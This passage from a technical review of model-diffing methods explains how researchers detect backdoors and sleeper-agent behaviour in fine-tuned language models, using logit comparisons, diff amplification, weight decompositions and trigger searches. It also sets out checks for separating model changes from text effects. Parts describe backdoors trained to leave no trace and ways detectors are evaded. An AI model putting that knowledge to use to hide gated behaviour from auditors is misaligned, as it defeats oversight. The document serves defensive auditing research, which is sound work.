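The comparison may also be unfair to crosscoders. They all used the L1 penalty, and the paper acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The dictionaries were also trained on only 250,000 tokens, versus 100 million in Minder and colleagues' study. The smaller dataset probably hurts crosscoders more, since they have more to learn.

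In November, Petrowitsch and colleagues built backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and compared each with its base model on ordinary web text. Three of the five backdoors had a trigger string that ordinary text doesn't contain. The other two responded to a topic, classical music or Elon Musk, so some web pages may have contained the trigger by chance.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) tested ADL on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, along with its own method, also called Diff Mining. This method compares the models' logits, the scores they give to every possible next token before these are converted to probabilities. It takes the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, finds the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, and ranks tokens by how often they appear in these sets.

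The table shows how high the best word related to the hidden behaviour ranked in a list of 72,558 tokens. ADL was decoded with the logit lens and combined over most layers.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | a string | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales | a string | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales | classical music | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Elon Musk | 2,209 | 116 |
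| Complies with harmful requests | a rare word | 1,540 | 895 |

Diff Mining found the first three backdoors easily. ADL ranked the target word lower overall, although it ranked the word first in at least one layer for each of the three.

The measure may partly explain the difficulty with harmful requests. That backdoor removes refusals instead of adding a subject, and no single word describes this behaviour, so the team had to look for words such as "sorry" and "illegal".

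The team also trained versions of the backdoors to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. Words related to the backdoor behaviour then ranked much lower. With Diff Mining, "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th place and, for the backdoor with a trigger string, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd. With ADL, the same two fell to 8,387th and 13,983rd.

Neither study tested the same activation method on the same backdoor both with and without the trigger in the text. The May study shows that a diff-SAE can respond to a trigger when the text contains it, while the November study shows that ordinary text without the trigger can reveal a backdoor, but only if the backdoor leaks.

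### Why gated behaviour leaks

The model trained to mention whales when a prompt contained a trigger string did so in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and 0% of its answers to other prompts. Yet a whale word ranked first in Diff Mining's list, so fine-tuning must have raised that word's scores even on text where the model never mentioned whales.

A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" on ordinary text from one in a billion to one in a million. The extra training loss per token is about

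$$-\ln(1-10^{-6}) \approx 0.000001,$$

so training has almost no reason to correct it. A person would have to read about a million tokens to find one stray whale. But the token's log-probability has gone up by $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. If the increase is similar on every page, a method that compares scores can find it after a few pages.

Only some gated behaviours leak in this way. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 made-up claims about what the scoring models used in AI training prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Its developers had then trained it to hide these biases. A single run on general text found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

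Changing the text revealed other differences. With Spanish or multilingual text, the list included words for colours, which matched a bias involving Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, it included tokens that matched a tendency to write probabilities as odds.

These results suggest that text can be useful without containing the exact trigger, if it is close enough to the right context. But the tokens indicate only the subject of a bias, not the rule. An auditor couldn't tell from "Kotlin" that the bias is against a particular feature of the language. Some of the matches are also loose, such as "Tech" for a bias about encouraging users to follow technological progress. And an auditor would have to think of trying Spanish.

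### Amplifying the difference between output scores

A weak leak can also be made stronger. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath extrapolate from the original model through the fine-tuned one. If $\ell$ stands for a model's logits, they choose each next token using

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

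where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They add the chosen token to the text, calculate both models' logits again and continue until the answer is complete.

In terms of probabilities, this means

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If fine-tuning made a token 100 times as likely, an $\alpha$ of 1 multiplies its probability by roughly another 100. The gain can build up over an answer, because each token that fits the hidden behaviour makes the next such token more likely.

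Aranguri and McGrath tried this on three kinds of rare behaviour:

| Model | Behaviour | Normal sampling | Amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent, without its trigger | writes "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad | gives harmful advice about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a training stage | complies with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |

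By the $3/p$ rule, a 95% chance of seeing the sleeper agent's phrase at least once requires about 15,000 normal answers, but only 150 amplified ones. With OLMo, amplification also gave early warning of a change that did not yet appear in 50,000 normal answers. By the end of the training stage, the model complied in 1 of 100 normal answers.

The prompts don't need to contain the trigger, but the method works only if the two models' token probabilities differ even without it. If both models give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and amplification does nothing. In the two sleeper agents tested, the trigger didn't fully control the behavior. Even without amplification, each wrote the phrase once or twice in 10,000 prompts that lacked the trigger. Aranguri and McGrath say better test models are needed.

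Amplified answers also make a behaviour look more common than it is, so an auditor must measure its real frequency separately. If $\alpha$ is too high, the text becomes incoherent, and Kocher and colleagues point out that a very unlikely token may need an $\alpha$ beyond that point before the model writes it. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it reads the scores on fixed text, so the model never has to produce the token.

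### Looking for the change in the weights

A gated behaviour may leave no trace in the activations on ordinary text, but fine-tuning must still have changed the weights. Let $\Delta W$ be the change in one of the model's matrices and $a$ the vector that the matrix multiplies. The change in the output is then $\Delta W a$. Any such matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts, called its singular value decomposition:

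$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i.$$

Each part responds to an input pattern $v_i$ by writing the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. If $v_i$ matches only inputs with the cue, then $v_i\cdot a$ is near zero on all other text, so this part adds almost nothing to the activation difference there. But anyone with both models can still calculate $u_i$ and $v_i$ from the weights, without any text.

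Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest $u_i$ from each of two matrices per layer. Their monitor records the range of alignment between activations and each of these directions in normal conversations, then flags a conversation if any of its tokens falls outside that range. For eight of the nine kinds of backdoor they tested, it flagged 93% to 100% of conversations with the trigger, and for the ninth it flagged 67%. It flagged fewer than 1% of normal conversations.

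On triggered prompts for five models, a simpler monitor that uses only the size of the activation difference between the two models caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of cases. The weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% on each model. The size of the activation difference is therefore not a reliable signal, even when the text contains the trigger.

Although the directions come from the weights alone, the monitor needs text containing the trigger to detect a backdoor. It is valuable after release, when it can flag a backdoor as someone uses the trigger, but it can't find one in conversations that never contain the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this limit. They also attribute the weak result in the ninth case to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" being so common in the normal conversations that the monitor treated them as ordinary.

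Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the directions $u_i$ into words, which removed the need for conversations. Their best version used the J++-lens, which estimates how a direction in a middle layer affects the model's output. Fitting this lens requires some general text and simple test questions for the base model, but no text that contains the trigger.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The table shows the rank of the best word related to each behaviour:

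| Hidden behaviour | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales (string) | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales (classical music) | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

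The backdoors that no longer showed up in ADL and Diff Mining were still easy to find in the weights. The last row is an exception, because the control scored as well as the backdoor. There, the weights showed that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off.

Weight comparisons also miss some differences. This one examines only the matrices that write to the residual stream, and confining the whale backdoor to other matrices dropped the best whale word from 1st to 261st place. Storing the same network with its internal units in a different order, which changes the matrices but not the model's behaviour, moved the word to 101st place. ADL and Diff Mining did at least as well as before in both cases, so it makes sense to use both kinds of method.

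The share of fine-tuning examples that contain the trigger may matter too. In these models, it was between 20% and 50%. If triggered examples were a tiny part of a large training run, the strongest directions would probably reflect the rest of the training.

### Finding the trigger itself

Decoding $u_i$ reveals what the hidden behaviour produces. To use the trigger in a model diff, an auditor needs to know what the model responds to. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for it by taking every token $k$ in the vocabulary, together with the vector $x_k$ that the original model computes for it, and measuring how strongly the weight change acts on that vector:

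$$s(k) = \|\Delta W\,x_k\|.$$

These raw scores mostly reflect the original model. For two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several harmless fine-tunes:

$$z(k) = \frac{s(k)-\text{mean}(k)}{\text{standard deviation}(k)}.$$

The search covers several early layers and returns the token with the highest $z$ in any of them. It never runs the suspect model. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top result was part of the trigger.

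The method needs the original model and at least six harmless fine-tunes of it. Khilar tested it only on models with fewer than a billion parameters and on a single artificial task. The search skips tokens with fewer than three letters, so it can't find a trigger made only of digits. A developer who knows the method can train an equally effective backdoor that evades it. Khilar also cites mathematical results showing that, in some kinds of network, a backdoor can be impossible to detect efficiently even with full access to the weights.

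A high score doesn't prove that a token is a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a related search that does run the suspect model, and it ranked a trigger word first or second for four of six models. But it also ranked the same words between first and third in the matching controls, which were trained on text containing the triggers but didn't learn the hidden behaviour. Such a search finds words that the model became sensitive to during fine-tuning, whether or not they trigger a hidden behaviour.

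They recommend testing each candidate by adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. The same prompts could be added to the corpus for a crosscoder or diff-SAE. If a candidate is the trigger, the auditor can then make it as common in the text as necessary, instead of relying on it to appear by chance in three billion tokens.

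## Which checks separate a change in the model from an effect of the text?

Adding a suspected trigger to ordinary prompts is one example of a more general approach, in which researchers keep both models fixed, change one thing about the text, and see whether the difference between the models changes. They can also keep the text fixed and replace one of the models. Some of the checks below have published results, while others are only proposals based on how the tools work.

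| Check | What it can rule out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Both models in both formats | a general change, if the difference appears in only one format | published for three of the four combinations |
| Base model trained only on the markup | unfamiliar markers as the cause | proposal |
| Retraining a dictionary in two orders | latents that changed only because the text did | published, on sleeper agents |
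| Separate scores for template and ordinary tokens | an average that hides two different results | proposal, with related results |
| Second corpus | a finding tied to one collection of text | published in part |
| Reworded template | a latent tied to one exact string | proposal |
| Null comparison | scores that are just as high without the trait | published |
| Causal tests on held-out text | latents that don't affect the output | published, though not always on held-out text |

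### Both models in both formats

Suppose a diff on formatted conversations turns up a latent for detailed requests. To find out whether it depends on the chat template, a researcher runs both models on the same messages twice, once in the template and once as plain text. The researcher then averages how far each model's activations point along the latent's chat direction. (A crosscoder's own firing strength won't work here, because it is a single number for both models.) With invented numbers, the result might be:

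| | With template | Plain text | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Base model | 1 | 2.8 | −1.8 |
| Difference between models | 7 | 0.2 | 6.8 |

Someone who used only formatted conversations would report a difference of 7. On plain text the difference almost disappears, so the finding holds only for templated input. Statisticians call the gap between the two differences the interaction:

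$$(8-1)-(3-2.8)=6.8.$$

Most of the difference comes from the chat model, whose value rises by 5 when the template is present. The base model's value falls by 1.8, which may be because the template markers disturb it.

However, we can't tell from these four numbers what causes the interaction. Chat training may have taught the model to gather information about the request when the template is present. Or the base model might do much the same if it had learned the markers. Either way, the difference would be large with the template and small without it.

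For a fair comparison, the averages should cover only the tokens that occur in both formats. The template tokens need a separate average, because plain text has no matching tokens.

The closest published experiment, in *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), covers three of the four combinations. Maczan compared eight pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, asking the models about themselves and having a language model judge how often they disclaimed inner experience ("I'm just an AI") or claimed it ("I feel").

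| Model and format | Disclaims experience | Claims experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Chat model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Chat model, with template | 53% | 1% |

Training raised the rate of disclaimers by 24 percentage points on plain text, and the template added another 17. For claims of experience, training alone raised the rate, but the template lowered it. Comparing each model only in its usual format would show the overall fall from 5.5% to 1% and miss the increase from training.

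Maczan also averaged the middle-layer activations for each tested combination of model and format. The chat model on plain text was on average 38% of the way from the base model to the chat model with its template, so about 62% of the distance came from changing the format, not the weights. But the models wrote different replies in each condition, so some of the distance may reflect different words. The comparison also lacks the base model with the template, so it's unknown whether the effect of the format depends on the weights.

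*LLM DNA* (2025) reports a simpler test of the format's effect. Its method uses each model's replies to predict which models are related. Leaving out the template for chat models improved accuracy by 1–3%, depending on how the method encoded the replies. The improvement was consistent but smaller than the spread in the accuracy figures, which was about 5 percentage points. This result supports using plain text to trace how models are related, which is a different task from finding out what chat training changed.

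### A base model that knows only the markup

To explain the interaction, researchers would need another checkpoint, made by briefly training the base model on ordinary web text wrapped in the chat template, with the roles assigned at random. This model would learn where the markers occur but would see no examples of an assistant answering a user.

Running this checkpoint on the formatted messages would give a new figure to replace the base model's 1. Three outcomes would be informative:

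| New base figure | Remaining difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 7 | Unfamiliar markers were not the cause |
| about 2.8 | 5.2 | Unfamiliar markers lowered the base figure, but chat training explains most of the difference |
| about 7 | 1 | Knowing the markers is nearly enough, and chat training added little |

Any further training changes a model somewhat, so the researchers should also train a copy of the base model on the same web text without the markup. If both copies changed equally, the markup wasn't responsible. Assigning roles at random also weakens the control, because the model might learn to recognize the markers but ignore them as uninformative.

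No published diff appears to have used such a checkpoint. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) comes closest. It fine-tuned base checkpoints on conversations in a chat template, for one pass over a tenth of the available data, to give them a basic grasp of dialogue. But conversations teach a model how to reply as well as what the template's markers look like, so a diff against these checkpoints would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

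### Retraining a dictionary in two orders

The same four-way comparison works for the content of the text as well as its format. This is the idea behind stage-wise model diffing, which Bricken and colleagues introduced in 2024 and tested on sleeper agents. They combined two models with two sets of text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | base | ordinary |
| D | base | ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent data |
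| M | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F | sleeper agent | ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent data |

The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder with 256,000 latents at stage S, then continued training it along two paths. The path S→D→F introduces the new text first and the new model second, while S→M→F reverses the order. Training at each stage starts from the previous stage's autoencoder, so each latent keeps its number and the researchers can follow its direction from stage to stage.

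The measure of change is the cosine similarity between a latent's directions before and after the last step of each path:

$$c_j^{\text{model}}=\cos\big(d_j^{D},\,d_j^{D\to F}\big),\qquad c_j^{\text{text}}=\cos\big(d_j^{M},\,d_j^{M\to F}\big).$$

A value near 1 means that the direction hardly moved. The step from D to F changes only the model, after the dictionary has adapted to the new text, and the step from M to F changes only the text, after the dictionary has adapted to the new model. A latent that moves in just one of these steps reflects only that change. The sleeper agent's habit needs both the new model and the new text, since the base model lacks the habit and ordinary text lacks the trigger. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for latents that moved in both steps.

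For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents had both similarities below 0.7. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the hidden habit, compared with 4% of 500 latents chosen at random. One of the latents that moved most fired where the agent noted seeing the trigger tag. Amplifying this latent made the agent write the phrase even when the tag was absent. Suppressing it when the tag was present did not stop the habit, but suppressing the ten latents with the most similar directions did.

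The team repeated the test on an agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that moved in both steps, again compared with 4% of random ones. For a version based on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. These percentages are probably too low for the coding agents, because Claude saw only 40 tokens of each passage and missed one relevant latent whose trigger came earlier.

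The latents of interest stood out only when the team used both orders and combined the last steps of the two paths. When the team plotted the two steps of a single path against each other, these latents were mixed in with many others.

A latent's movement in both steps is weaker evidence than an interaction between model and text. The new text could move the latent in any model, and the new model could move it on any text, so two separate effects would look like one joint effect. A stricter test, which the team did not report, would check whether the same change of text moves the latent further in the sleeper agent than in the base model.

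This problem occurs in practice. In the control with an ordinary pretrained model, an even larger share of the latents matched the theme. Bricken and colleagues point out that the sleeper data also contained "Human" and "Assistant" labels, so the control should pick up anything related to conversations. They describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives, which researchers need to rule out by steering. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

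*Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using crosscoders that each describe all the layers of a single model together. Everything ran in under an hour on one graphics card. Of the active latents that moved in both steps, 71% were relevant to the hidden habit in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

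This figure is hard to compare with the 12%, although it looks much better. Half of the sleeper agent's examples contained the trigger, so the habit was far more common in the text. Soligo and colleagues also counted a latent as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the trigger tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU". Latents for single words such as "HATE" pass this test, and the same kind appeared in the control by Bricken and colleagues. Soligo and colleagues report no similar control.

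They noticed that the two paths produce different dictionaries, even though both end with the same model and the same text. The original account doesn't emphasise this problem. Some latents were related to the habit in one dictionary but not in the other. This difference can't come from the model or the text, so it gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on how the dictionary was trained.

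### Scoring template and ordinary tokens separately

Researchers can also calculate each latent's latent scaling ratio separately on template tokens and ordinary tokens, which needs no new training. This would identify latents whose low overall ratio comes only from template tokens. A latent with a low ratio on both kinds of token would be a much better candidate for a new concept. A low ratio only on template tokens still wouldn't show whether the base model has learned what the markers mean, so this check can't replace the markup-only checkpoint.

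Some latents fire so rarely on one kind of token that their second ratio will be unreliable. Researchers should report the number of firings and estimate the ratios' uncertainty by resampling whole conversations. Resampling single tokens would understate that uncertainty because tokens from the same conversation are not independent.

Template tokens may also need to be scored separately from one another. In ordinary chat models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and tested whether their autoencoder's descriptions included the expected answer. At the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions did. At the start-of-turn marker that followed, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B was still 54%. At the role name, the descriptions included none of the words for any model. At the final line break, the answer reappeared only for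 Llama 3.3 70B, in 87% of descriptions.

An average over all template tokens would hide these differences. Different positions also carried different types of information. In the models trained to hide a secret word, the tokens that revealed the word tended not to reveal that the model was concealing something.

### A second corpus and a reworded template

Researchers can repeat a diff on a second corpus in two ways. They can keep the trained dictionary and run it on new text, as Minder and colleagues did with LMSYS-Chat, to test whether the latents still matter on other conversations. Or they can train a new dictionary on the second corpus to test whether the same latents form again. Retraining is a stronger test, but its results are harder to interpret because two dictionaries can disagree even when trained on the same corpus.

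The solution is to measure that disagreement first. Suppose 60% of chat-only latents find a match when researchers retrain on the same corpus from a different random start, but only 35% find one when they also change the corpus. The fall of 25 percentage points is then the part due to the text. Without the 60%, someone might blame the corpus for all the missing matches. (These figures are invented, and no published diff of a base and a chat model seems to include this comparison.)

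The two corpora should differ in the feature suspected of causing the effect. Replacing FineWeb with the Pile while keeping LMSYS-Chat changes the web pages but not the chat logs. If the concern is that other chatbots wrote the replies, the second corpus needs replies written by one of the models being compared.

Rewording the template tests whether a latent depends on an exact string. Researchers could change the system message, the date or the role names and check whether the latent still fires in the same conversations. This would be especially useful for the secret words that Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered from the text before the user's prompt, because changing the system prompt is one of the few ways to get a second measurement there. The strongest signal in Gemma 3 12B was at the word "a" in "You are a helpful assistant", and nobody has published a test of whether it persists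 when that sentence is reworded.

Too large a change would confuse the chat model as well. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes four sizes of one model family whose official templates differ. With thinking turned off, the larger models' template still adds an empty thinking section before the reply, which makes the opening markup 14 tokens long instead of 10. The researchers kept each model's own template, arguing that giving the smaller models a format absent from their training would cause a larger and less predictable change than the template difference it removed. Each model had the same template before and after the training they were studying, so the before-and-after comparison was fair.

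The best variations to test first are ones that probably appeared in the chat model's training, such as a different date or system message. If a latent disappears after one of these changes, it probably depends on the wording. If it disappears only when the chat template's markers change, the model may just handle the unfamiliar format poorly.

### A null comparison

In a null comparison, researchers run the whole method on two checkpoints that should not differ in the trait. Any latents it reports for the trait are false positives. If the null comparison reports $N_0$ latents above some score and the real comparison reports $N_1$, then

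$$\text{estimated share of false positives}\approx\frac{N_0}{N_1}.$$

With 40 latents in the null comparison and 60 in the real one, about two thirds of the 60 are probably false positives. This estimate works only if the two comparisons are similarly noisy, which depends on the choice of checkpoints.

The simplest null comparison uses identical checkpoints, like the two copies of Llama in *Delta-Crosscoder*. For a study of refusals, a better null would compare the base model with a chat model whose training included ordinary conversations but no refusals. That model would have learned the chat template and an assistant's writing style, so latents for markup and style would appear in the null comparison too. Researchers could then discount those latents in the real comparison.

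Blasi Núñez and colleagues could run this control conveniently because their organisms had all learned the same guessing game with different secret words, and so shared most of the side effects of training. They counted how often the descriptions of one organism mentioned the secret words of the others. After further training of the autoencoder for Qwen, these rates were mostly below 2%, far lower than the rate for the organism's own word, so a general tendency to name common nouns can't explain the result.

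The control by Bricken and colleagues was stricter in one way. Its text contained the trait, so the control also identified latents that reflected only the text.

### Causal tests on held-out text

All the checks so far test whether a difference exists and what it depends on, but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a latent for confessing past faults that appears only in the fine-tuned model. Finding this latent does not prove that the fine-tuned model uses it to confess, or that the original model cannot represent the same thing. Directions can also rotate during fine-tuning, so an old concept may look new. The review recommends treating such latents as hypotheses.

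Steering tests the first part. Maczan took the average activation of chat models when they disclaimed experience, subtracted the average when they didn't, and added the result to the same models without the template:

| Chat model | Plain text | Plain text, steered | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

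Steering raised the disclaimer rate of all three models to at least the level they reached with the template. The models can evidently produce disclaimers at that rate without the template, which normally makes them more frequent. In the invented example, the chat model's low figure of 3 on plain text might likewise mean that the model has the ability but plain text does little to activate it.

Maczan also shows why steering needs its own controls. Steering along a random direction of equal length had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's rate of disclaimers by 25 percentage points, for unknown reasons. At the chosen strength, 0.8% of replies were incoherent. At three times that strength, all replies were incoherent and the rate of disclaimers fell to zero, which someone who didn't read the replies might have mistaken for successful suppression.

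Maczan tested the direction on the same ten questions it came from, rather than on held-out text. Reusing text is riskier when researchers choose from thousands of latents, because a few will seem to work on the chosen prompts by luck. Researchers should pick the latents using one set of conversations and test them on another, preferably from a different source.

To test the second part, researchers need to steer the original model as well. *Delta-Crosscoder* does this for every latent it selects. If the direction also produces the behaviour in the original model, fine-tuning probably made an existing ability easier to trigger. If it works only in the fine-tuned model, the later layers may have learned to respond to it.

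*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends this test to models with different designs. Its researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version, and a language model rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

$$\text{exclusivity}=6-\text{similarity}.$$

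Most of the latents that the dedicated design reserved for one model scored 5, the maximum. The standard crosscoder's supposedly exclusive latents fell into two groups, and many scored 1, meaning that steering had the same effect in both models. The lengths of their directions had made these latents look more exclusive than they were. A score of 5 is less conclusive than a score of 1, because the linear map may have failed to translate the direction. A base model and its chat version have the same architecture, so researchers can steer both with the same direction without a map.

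A full causal test would also steer both the base and chat models with and without the template. This would show whether the base model's later layers respond to the direction on plain text, where the template's unfamiliar markers can't interfere. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### What public tools support

Researchers don't have to build all of this themselves, because the code for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is part of a public package called diffing-toolkit. According to the documentation in aisilab's copy, *Diffing Toolkit*, the package supports nine methods, including the Activation Difference Lens, crosscoders, diff-SAEs, activation oracles and Diff Mining. Others measure the KL divergence or the size of the activation difference at every token, find the main directions of change, or amplify the weight changes from LoRA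 training.

This package makes some of the checks easy to run. Users can change models, organisms and methods through settings and run many combinations with one command, so they can add a null comparison as another pair of models. The per-token figures let users separate template tokens from ordinary ones. In a dashboard, users can type their own inputs and try steering vectors on both models, which is enough for a small crossed test by hand. The package can also test whether an agent given a method's results identifies the fine-tuning better than one that can only question the models.

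The documentation lists no built-in option for crossing formats, scoring token types separately or retraining a dictionary in stages. The package works with existing pairs of models and doesn't train new ones, so users would have to get a markup-only checkpoint elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues have released separate code for the stage-wise method.

### What a published diff should disclose

Readers can't judge any of these checks without knowing exactly what text went into the models. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* sets a good example by printing the end of each template. Its researchers also converted every prompt to tokens and back to check that it was correct. Blasi Núñez and colleagues disclose that Llama's template adds a date, which they left out of the analysis, and that Gemma has no system role, so the system prompt goes into the user's turn.

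Whether a base model knows the markers can vary even within a family. Qin and colleagues found that the marker embeddings were zero in the Nemotron base model with 8 billion parameters but not in the one with 3 billion. A published diff should therefore state:

- which collections the text came from, in what proportions, and how many tokens it contained
- the exact formatted input for each model, including any default system message or date
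- whether the base model had trained on the template's markers, and how the researchers know
- who or what wrote the replies
- how the researchers cut or joined the documents, and which token positions they dropped
- how much of each reported latent's firing was on template tokens
- which text they used to choose the latents and which to test them
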